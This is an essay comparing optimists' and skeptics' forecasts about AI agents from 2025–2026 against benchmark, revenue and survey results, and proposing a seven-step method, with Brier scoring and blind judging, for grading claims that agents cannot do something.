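Marcus's prediction that agents would be far from reliable in 2025 looks less impressive because his opponents expected the same. In April 2025, *AI 2027*, which forecast that AI might transform the world within a few years, predicted that the agents of mid-2025 would be "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable". Both sides were right, so we can judge which of them understands agents better only from questions on which their predictions differed.

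The two sides rarely made forecasts about the same question, though Patel and the two Anthropic researchers did disagree about whether dependable computer-using agents would exist by the end of 2026. The next best approach is to judge the optimists by the same standard as the skeptics, checking their original words and dates against what happened and noting who measured it. Optimists here are people who expected agents to improve quickly, and many of them fear the consequences.

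### Agents in the workforce

NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reports that on 6 January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people "may see" the first agents "join the workforce" during the year and "materially change the output of companies". Newport reports that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of tasks for agents, and that Marc Benioff of Salesforce predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

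Altman's "may" makes his sentence almost impossible to refute. If he meant that he expected this to happen, as Newport assumes, the first half came true for programming. By September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million. A material change in what companies produce is harder to find. AI of all kinds, not only agents, assisted just 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

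The best case for calling Altman late instead of wrong comes from his own company. Until June 2026, OpenAI's researchers worked more hours in total than their agents did. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But an agent that runs for eight hours and fails still adds a full workday to the count. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, but not how many researchers they could replace.

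### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more precise forecast on 10 March 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, decide on its design and judge whether it was secure.

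Fortune (2025) reported this as 90% of all the code produced. Amodei had said only "the code", which could mean the world's code or the code at companies like his. He also did not say how to count it. If a programmer has an agent write 900 lines and writes the hardest 100 by hand, AI has written 90% of the code by line count, even if those 100 lines took most of the day.

Speed is easier to check than the share of lines. Around September 2025, when Amodei's six months ran out, Anthropic surveyed 30 of its employees who used Claude Code most heavily. Their median estimate was that AI made them 1.25 times as fast, so a ten-hour job would take eight hours. If even they gained so little, AI was hardly writing 90% of the world's code. By April 2026 Anthropic's staff put the speedup at about four times. These are the employees' own estimates, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*,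 suspects that they are too high. The surveys also covered different groups. The results suggest that Amodei was wrong about the world's code and perhaps several months early about Anthropic's.

In the same conversation, Amodei also predicted with 70 or 80% confidence that in two, three or maybe four years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work, including tasks that take months. That forecast is still open until 2029, though the best score on the Remote Labor Index, 16.1%, is far from "any remote work".

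Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this forecast into a testable claim and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. It praised the company for making a prediction but called for intermediate ones, so that outsiders could check progress before the final date.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman set a goal of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the goal, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

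This is the only forecast by a company leader here that has both a clear deadline and a claim that it was met on time. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the claim rests on the company's own metrics. The success rates OpenAI highlighted cover tasks of up to eight hours, while its definition extends to tasks of a few days. The frequent human interventions in OpenAI's data are consistent with the definition, because a human intern also works under direction. However, the definition sets no required success rate.

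Independent tests have not settled the question either. The Princeton team whose reviewers rejected two AI-written papers had given the agents open-ended research questions, while OpenAI claimed success only on well-defined tasks. OpenAI met its goal by its own measure, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. An outside group could test this by choosing a few dozen well-defined tasks that take several days, agreeing on a pass rate beforehand, and having researchers who don't work for OpenAI judge the results.

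### How much being late matters

Amodei later told Patel that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", although he might not have predicted the direction that code took. That margin is large at the current rate of progress. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months, and at that rate an agent a year behind schedule can handle tasks only about a tenth as long as forecast.

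A forecast that comes true a year late was right about what agents could become but wrong about the pace. But a company that hired fewer people in 2025 because it expected agents to do the work would have suffered whether the forecast came true late or never did.

### The authors of *AI 2027* grade themselves

The AI Futures Project included enough numerical predictions in *AI 2027* to measure later how far progress had fallen behind them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) divides actual progress by predicted progress, so a milestone expected after six months that took nine gives a pace of 67%. It concludes that the quantities that could be measured had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

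The overall figure averages predictions that varied widely in accuracy. The forecasters had predicted that the best agent would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the programming test, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of their central model but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the forecasters preferred to average by category to keep that topic from dominating.

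They had predicted that companies would advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, and that few people would use them. They judged this prediction correct. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 showed it booking a trip, and such products struggled to find users.

They had also forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, and outsiders disagreed about how close that was. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) criticized a public tracker for crediting the scenario with "100% accuracy" by counting predictions that were vague or already true, and argued that the two benchmark scores were the only real test for the period. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the forecasts late "by weeks, not months". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September, and a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% on 3 October.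 The GPT-5 system's name indicates that it chose the best of ten attempts, so its score does not show how well a single attempt would do.

Readers of that post objected that the new scores came from OSWorld-Verified, while the forecast referred to the original test. The change raised some models' scores and lowered others', with Claude Sonnet 3.7 going from 28% to 36% and OpenAI's Operator from 38% to 31%. Readers also objected that the scenario appeared in April, only about four months before August. A one-month delay was therefore a 25% error, and the same proportion would matter much more on a forecast for 2027.

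In 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the forecast pace. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. It calculated that at 75% of the forecast pace, AI would become so good at coding in mid-2027 that a company would rather lose its software engineers than give it up.

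The scenario was faster than the authors' median expectation, so a pace below 100% does not mean that they forecast badly. They had mostly chosen what seemed most likely at each point, and a scenario built that way tends to finish too early. Suppose a project has three steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking ten. Adding up the most likely time for each step gives 12 months, but all three steps go that quickly only about 22% of the time. The median time for the whole project is 18 months.

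### What the panels expected

Forecasting panels are a better comparison, because many people answer the same question by the same date. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to make forecasts for the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

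| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
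| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These optimists underestimated progress in operating a computer, the skill that Patel and Karpathy doubted most in 2025. Among the benchmarks, they clearly overestimated progress only in programming. Epoch AI found no significant difference between those who expected very capable machines by 2030 and those who expected them later, so people's long-run views were not much help in forecasting one year.

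The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

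The medians are close to what METR's old trend predicts. A horizon of 1.5 hours that doubles every seven months reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of December, while one that doubles every 3.6 months reaches about 7.6 hours. The panelists may have reasoned in some other way, but they would have been more accurate if they had used the faster trend. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the model that passed the public's median already existed when the survey opened. Todd, who dates the three-hour mark to April, was on the same panel and forecast six hours.

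### Todd's review and Newport's account

Benjamin Todd, who has written widely about when AGI might arrive, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months.

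Todd's own misses support the first part of his conclusion. He forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% by the end of 2025. He says he underestimated partly because he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often picked a number halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one.

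Todd's verdict on company leaders is more generous, but he also judged them more loosely than the panels, which he tested on numbers, because few of the leaders' statements contain a number to check. A rule that allows forecasts three times as long as promised would excuse most people who got the direction right. Under it, Amodei's claim about code had until September 2026, and Altman's claim about the workforce has until the end of 2027. Critics whose forecasts are off by the same factor deserve the same allowance.

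Newport, writing about the same period in January 2026, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He said that the promised agents had not arrived outside programming and that nobody knew how to build the "digital employees" that companies had announced. He proposed that people stop reacting to predictions and respond only to what AI can do now.

Todd and Newport disagree mostly because they measured different things. Todd scored mainly benchmarks and revenue, while Newport asked whether agents had changed office work. Todd agrees that AI had no large effect on employment or economic output in this period, and says most forecasters, himself included, expected this. Newport was right that Altman and Benioff promised more than happened in 2025.

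Newport's account is weaker as an explanation. Scores on OSWorld tripled during the year in which he says agents failed to spread beyond programming, so agents were getting better at using computers even though the products disappointed. One of his readers suggested that programming came first because it has much more structure than booking flights or negotiating over property. Another argued that firms must redesign their work before agents can change it, as they did when they moved from paper to computers, and that this could take decades. Either explanation would allow agents to become capable of tasks well before they are widely used for them.

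His advice to consider only present abilities is also a forecast, because anyone who uses it to plan a year ahead assumes that agents will not change. The best 80% time horizon that METR had measured doubled in less than three weeks in the spring of 2026. Someone who ignored every prediction would have been further off than any of the panel's median forecasts.

### Capability and its effects

The optimists were most wrong about how agents would affect work. Their forecasts of how much agents would change companies mostly came true late, if at all. They were roughly right, or too cautious, about what agents could do on tests, with SWE-bench Verified as the main exception. Patel has made a similar point, that models become impressive as fast as the optimists expect but useful only as fast as the skeptics expect.

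*AI 2027* assumed that AI would speed up the software side of research at AI companies 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR then ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping even at the start of the forecast. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of them explained that this revision, rather than slow growth since then, accounts for most of the shortfall. Their original estimate was too high because it relied on a survey of programmers who like their tools, which is a poor substitute for timing their work.

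Revenue is the large exception, because almost everyone underestimated it. Todd reports that superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that it passed $100 billion in July. The 2025 survey's forecast was too low by nearly a factor of two. Epoch AI found that the survey's starting figure for revenue was a few months old, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, and the actual revenue was $30.4 billion.

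Customers are clearly getting something they value, which counts against Marcus's description of agents as mostly a dud. But revenue does not measure how often agents finish a job unaided, because customers who pay for agent time also pay for failed attempts.

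## How to score a claim that agents cannot do something

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his predictions about technology, commissioned reviews of his record. One counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct, and another counted 127 of 147. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh split his 1999 forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order. Of the statements they assessed, the volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true.

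The same doubt hangs over the people who argue about agents, because many of them mark their own work. Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* also graded themselves. Either may have been fair, but an outsider would want a method that treats both sides alike and leaves as little as possible to decide once the result is known. It could have seven steps:

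1. Identify the kind of claim.
2. Fill in the terms it leaves out: the system, the task, the scaffold and budget, the success rate and the date.
3. Score a literal reading and a charitable reading separately.
4. Turn the words into a range of probabilities.
5. Compare the score with a reference forecast made at about the same time.
6. Collect all of the person's claims, not only the famous ones.
7. Use judges who do not know who made the claim.

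### "Cannot" and "not reliably"

A critic who says agents cannot do something may be talking about what is possible, how often agents succeed, whether they are worth using, or how they work inside. Armstrong and colleagues count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including a claim that something is impossible. The law of conservation of energy, for example, implies that every perpetual-motion machine will fail, so one working machine would refute it. Likewise, "No agent can do this" covers every attempt, so one success refutes it, even after a thousand failures.

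A success counts against the claim only if someone confirms that the agent did the task the claim describes, had no help, did not exploit a flaw in the scoring program, and could not have copied the answer. A correct choice among four options proves little, because a guess is right a quarter of the time, but a valid plan of 1,729 steps, like GPT-5's elevator plan, could not plausibly be a lucky guess.

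A failure is much harder to interpret, because it concerns one model in one scaffold with one budget. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so the lower score was not the model's limit. Testers therefore have to do elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's abilities, before they conclude that it cannot do something. They should try several prompts and scaffolds, allow a generous budget, and publish what they tried. It would be better still if people who expect the agent to succeed did the eliciting.

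An agent can also fail many times in a row at a task it sometimes completes. Apple's researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time will fail all 25 attempts in about one in 20 such tests, so 25 failures cannot rule out an 11% success rate. After good elicitation and many failed attempts, the evidence supports saying that nobody has yet got an agent to do the task, which is a weaker claim than that agents cannot do it.

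A claim that agents cannot do a task "reliably" needs to specify a success rate. Otherwise any mistake would confirm it, and people make mistakes too. Once a critic names a rate, it usually takes fewer runs to show that an agent falls short of it than to show that the agent meets it. Three failures in 20 runs are strong evidence that an agent is less than 99% reliable, since a 99% reliable agent would do that badly in only about one in a thousand such tests. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent is at least 99% reliable takes 299 runs without a failure. Yet surprisingly few critics have named a rate.

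### Filling in the missing terms

The claim "Agents can't book a trip" leaves out almost all the details needed to score it. A complete version might say that no agent on general sale, working alone in its maker's own scaffold for at most an hour and $20, will book 95 of 100 varied trips correctly by 31 December 2027. Each added term can change the verdict. If the claim didn't specify the scaffold, a critic could dismiss a success that relied on a checking program. If it didn't set a budget, an optimist could count a run that cost more than the trip. If it had no deadline, it could be proved false but never confirmed.

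The scorer has now partly written the claim, which is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues warn against stretching an opponent's claim until it is easy to refute, or shrinking one's own until it is safe. They recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version. When several versions are reasonable, it is better to score both a literal and a charitable reading and publish both results.

The case of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus shows why one score may not be enough. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI research to alchemy, wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and recommended considering non-digital machines. Read literally, he was wrong, because digital computers went on to beat the best human chess players. Read charitably, he was predicting that the methods of 1965 would run into trouble with ambiguity and context, and that the optimism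 of the time would fade. Armstrong and colleagues found that prescient, partly because he was often right for the right reasons, and averaging the two verdicts would hide what he got right.

Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregarded this, because his 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit and people tend to misremember their own predictions as better than they were. A scorer should likewise judge a claim about agents by what the critic wrote at the time, even if he later explains it differently.

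Marcus's predictions for 2024 included "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". OpenAI released no model called GPT-5 that year, so the part in brackets came true. But reasoning models appeared in 2024, and many people would call them a massive advance. Whether Marcus was right depends on which part of the prediction matters more, and that is unclear from the wording.

### Turning words into a score

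Most claims about agents express confidence in words rather than numbers. In 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus quoted and disputed this remark in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. One reader may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 85%. The scorer should write down a probability range for the word before checking the outcome, and use the same range every time the word appears, whoever wrote it.

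The Brier score is then the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the claim is that no agent will meet the trip-booking standard by the end of 2027. A critic gives it a probability of 0.9, an optimist 0.3 and the reference forecast 0.5.

| Outcome | Critic (0.9) | Optimist (0.3) | Reference (0.5) |
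|---|---|---|---|
| No agent does it, so the claim holds | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| An agent does it, so the claim fails | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

If the claim holds, the critic scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and beats the reference by 0.24. If it fails, he scores 0.9² = 0.81 and loses to the reference by 0.56. He loses more than twice as much when wrong as he gains when right, so he beats the reference on average only if claims like this one hold more than 70% of the time. The optimist beats it only if they hold less than 40% of the time, and between 40% and 70% the cautious reference does best.

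Nobody can improve their expected score by shading their real opinion. If the true chance is q and a forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the forecaster, and the other is smallest when p equals q. A critic who exaggerates to get attention will therefore get a worse score over a long enough list of predictions.

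If the critic gave no number and wrote only that agents were "very unlikely" to manage it, one scorer might read the phrase as a 0.6 chance that the claim holds and another as 0.95. The scores are then 0.16 and 0.0025 if the claim holds, and 0.36 and 0.90 if it fails. The 0.6 reading stays fairly close to the reference's 0.25 in both cases, while the 0.95 reading gives either a near-perfect score or a terrible one. An admirer of the critic would pick 0.95 if the claim held and 0.6 if it failed, so the reading has to be fixed before the outcome is known.

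Vague language can greatly distort the verdict on one claim, but it matters less over a long record with both hits and misses. If the critic used the same phrase for ten claims and eight held, his average score would be 0.20 if the phrase meant a probability of 0.6 and 0.18 if it meant 0.95. The best single number for that record would have been 0.8, which scores 0.16.

### What other people expected

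A forecaster who predicts only what everyone expects can be right every time. The economist Bryan Caplan says he has won all 23 of his public bets, largely by betting against people who had made extreme claims. That takes judgment, but a perfect record on safe questions doesn't show that someone can predict surprises. Unlike the raw score, the reference forecast shows how hard the question looked at the time.

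Comparing a forecast with the market odds at the time can also help the forecaster. When a LessWrong user marked the GPT-5 prediction as false, Marcus protested that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent and that he deserved credit for saying otherwise. Another user looked up the old prediction markets and found one that, in January 2024, gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would arrive before January 2025. If Marcus's claim was only about a model named GPT-5, the market gave it a 24% chance and scores 0.58. Marcus scores 0.01 if he was 90% sure, which is much better than the market. If the claim was about any massive advance, he scores 0.81 at the same confidence.

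For older claims, there may be no market or survey to consult. Arb Research, a consultancy, had this problem when it scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that it rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to support it. Heinlein got 32% of his settled predictions right overall, but only one of the 17 rated 4 or 5. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the hard predictions than on the rest. Difficulty ratings made decades later can be biased by hindsight, so a forecast from the time is better when one exists.

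### What a bet reveals

Bets can make vague claims easier to score, since both sides must agree on a criterion and a date. Marcus has been involved in several. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his optimism about AI. The 2024 post about Musk reported that an investor had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. An offer that the other person ignores costs little and doesn't establish odds that both sides accept.

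Marcus and Brundage's bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* is more useful. If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can perform eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

At ten-to-one odds, Brundage can expect to break even or better only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of passing (20,000 divided by 22,000). Marcus can expect to profit at any lower chance, so his acceptance implies only that he puts it below 91%. Marcus and Brundage added a note that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not any lack of confidence on Marcus's part. Even Brundage's 91% is approximate, because a person may accept poor odds to test his views in public, especially if the money goes to charity.

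A January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance, which can serve as a reference forecast for this bet. Brundage's odds imply that he gave himself a 91% chance. If Marcus wins, the forecasters get a Brier score of 0.03 and Brundage gets 0.83, where lower is better. If Brundage wins, he gets 0.01 and the forecasters get 0.69. Marcus can't be scored until he gives a probability of his own.

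### Collecting the claims

People remember a forecaster's most striking claims, which are rarely typical. Karnofsky chose three writers because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, without first checking how their predictions had turned out. Arb Research then collected 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and extracted every prediction about technology it could find. It left out the fiction that had made them famous.

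Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, looked for Musk's predictions partly by searching his posts for words such as "predict" and "forecast". That method would miss most of the important sentences from critics of agents, who used phrases such as "They just don't work" and "doomed" instead. A search for critics' predictions has to include plain denials, and also what they expected agents to achieve, such as Marcus's remark that agents would one day be worth trillions.

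Two careful collections of predictions can still lead to opposite conclusions. Karnofsky judged his three writers' record to be fine, with overall shares of correct predictions from 32% for Heinlein to 47% for Clarke. *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Linch, 2022) summarizes the programmer Dan Luu's opposing view that futurists have done quite badly. Luu took his sample from Wikipedia's list of futurists, also without regard to their success, and found none with more than about 10% correct. He scored Kurzweil at 7%, on a list that an admirer had cited to claim 86% accuracy. The two projects covered different people and topics, and very likely marked predictions with different strictness. Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark for a good record, so neither project's percentages mean much without something to compare them with.

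### Marking the list

The LessWrong user who disputed the GPT-5 prediction was grading Marcus's whole list for 2024, at Marcus's request. Marcus had claimed seven out of seven. The grader wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which version looked closer to the truth. For example, Marcus had predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, so the opposite was fewer than seven or more than ten. The grader counted more than 20, which favored the opposite, but gave Marcus 0.35 of a point for being roughly on the right track. Marcus's prediction that nobody would robustly solve hallucination got full marks. The total was 3.25 out of seven, though the grader allowed that four or even five could be defended.

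A quick way to check whether a claim excludes anything is to state its opposite. If the opposite is absurd or meaningless, the claim is hardly a prediction. The grader thought Marcus's prediction of "modest lasting corporate adoption" failed this test, because its opposite was either almost no adoption or some of the fastest in American history, and he thought the latter had happened. Marcus replied that trying something out is not adopting it. The grader allowed that Marcus might have meant that only a modest share of the adoption would last, a different prediction that is easier to defend, but he still thought the case for it was weak.

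The test's result depends on how the scorer phrases the opposite of a claim. It is also harsher on precise forecasts than on loose ones, because the opposite of a narrow range such as "seven to ten" is always wide. And it doesn't account for how hard a forecast was to make. Marcus said that there were only about two models when he predicted seven to ten, and that his number surprised people. One of his readers replied that many people in their own circles had already expected dozens by the middle of 2023. Both may be right about the people they talked to, and a reference forecast from a wider group would show how bold the number was.

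The grader also knew whose predictions he was marking, and had disagreed with Marcus before. Marcus called the result biased, a charge that is hard to refute when the grading isn't blind. Armstrong and colleagues advise judging outsiders' predictions without knowing who made them. Where that is impossible, they suggest imagining a different author, such as Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury, and checking that the verdict stays the same. In their own cases, credentials could have misled a judge. The organizers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, had far better credentials than Dreyfus, and their 1955 proposal was sensible and modest in tone. But the proposal was wildly optimistic, while Dreyfus was largely right.

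For claims about agents, the judge would see the completed claim and the evidence, with the claimant's name, publication date and any characteristic phrases removed. Several people should judge each claim separately, so that the spread of their answers shows how ambiguous it was. Kurzweil's nine volunteers could not classify 11% of the statements they judged, which suggests some ambiguity in his wording that a single accuracy percentage would not show.

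### Two objections

A substantive explanation of how language models work usually implies that some things will happen and others won't, even if the critic who gave it never made a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues looked for such implications in an extreme case, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle held that a program might behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing, so he put no limit on what a machine could do. They still drew three predictions from the intuitions around the argument. One was that the symbolic AI programs of his day would not succeed, and they judged it correct.

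Sometimes a claim contains almost no testable prediction. For example, the theorem that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance allows for a machine that beats every person in every situation people ever meet, even though it sounds like a limit on AI. A claim like this about agents should fairly get no score, whether agents succeed or fail. An author who rejects the scorer's version of a claim can write another, as long as he does so before the outcome.

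The other objection is that the choice of criterion can decide who was right. Simular's agent Sai earned 73% of the partial credit on OSWorld 2.0 but finished only 28% of the tasks, so a critic who predicted that agents would stay below 50% on desktop work would be right on completed tasks and wrong on partial credit. The same objection applies to the Marcus–Brundage list, and one reader complained that its Pulitzer-level writing and Nobel-level discoveries require more than ordinary human ability. Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, which required eight tasks out of ten by the end of 2027, but they gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed AI achievements would happen before 2030. The two questions also differ in their lists and dates, but a low enough threshold could clearly have made Brundage the favourite.

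Deadlines can be as arbitrary as thresholds. Caplan won a bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. The best protection is to publish the verdict at several thresholds and dates. Readers can then see if a claim fails only at the easiest threshold, and the verdict no longer depends only on the threshold the scorer prefers. For new claims, the critic and an opponent should agree on the thresholds and dates in advance. For old claims, each side could propose a criterion, and the scorer could report the result under both.

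### Marcus and Amodei, step by step

We can apply the full method to two claims from early 2025, since their deadlines have passed. The probabilities and reference forecasts in the table are assumptions, because neither man gave a probability and nobody seems to have polled forecasters on these exact questions.

| Step | Marcus, 1 January 2025 | Amodei, 10 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Agents will be "far from reliable" in 2025, except perhaps in "very narrow use cases" | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months |
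| Kind | How often agents succeed | How much of a job AI does |
| Terms filled in | Any agent on sale, in its maker's scaffold at the normal price, right on 95% of ordinary office tasks, by 31 December | Any AI tool, at any cost, producing 90% of new lines of code, by 10 September |
| Literal reading | Programming is ordinary office work: held | All the code in the world: failed |
| Charitable reading | Programming is a narrow use: held | Anthropic's own code: probably failed, by some months |
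| Probability range | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Brier score | 0.04 to 0.0025 | 0.49 to 0.81 |
| Reference forecast | 0.85, which scores 0.02 | 0.1, which scores 0.01 |

Marcus was right, but he scored almost the same as the reference forecast: slightly worse on the lower reading of "high confidence" and slightly better on the higher one. The reference forecast gave his claim a high probability because even *AI 2027* expected the agents of 2025 to be unreliable. Whether he was right also depends a little on the threshold for "reliable". If 80% is enough, Opus 4.5 was reliable on software tasks of up to about half an hour, so the literal reading of his claim arguably fails. The charitable reading holds at both thresholds.

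Amodei scores very badly on either reading. Even if he meant code at companies like his own and was only early, he gets no credit for that under the Brier score, since he named the date himself. A scorer who wanted to reward being nearly right could add a second deadline, say a year later, but would then have to do the same for Marcus's claims. Raising the reference forecast to 0.3 would not help Amodei much, since the reference would still score only 0.09.

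The next step is to collect each forecaster's other predictions. For Marcus, these are all 25 predictions for 2025, the seven for 2024, his list for 2026, and his doubts that agents will become reliable this decade. For Amodei, they include his remark that AI might write essentially all code within a year, which deserves a lower probability because he said "might". They also include his forecast of systems as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners, which is unresolved.

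Finally, the judges should see the claims without names. Amodei's sentence would carry no sign that the speaker runs an AI company, so the judges would have to decide from the words alone whose code he meant. If most of them chose the world's code, the literal reading would deserve more weight. The judges could also see Marcus's sentence next to the *AI 2027* line about the agents of mid-2025. These two predictions are nearly the same but come from opposite camps, so judges who scored one much more generously than the other would have to explain why.
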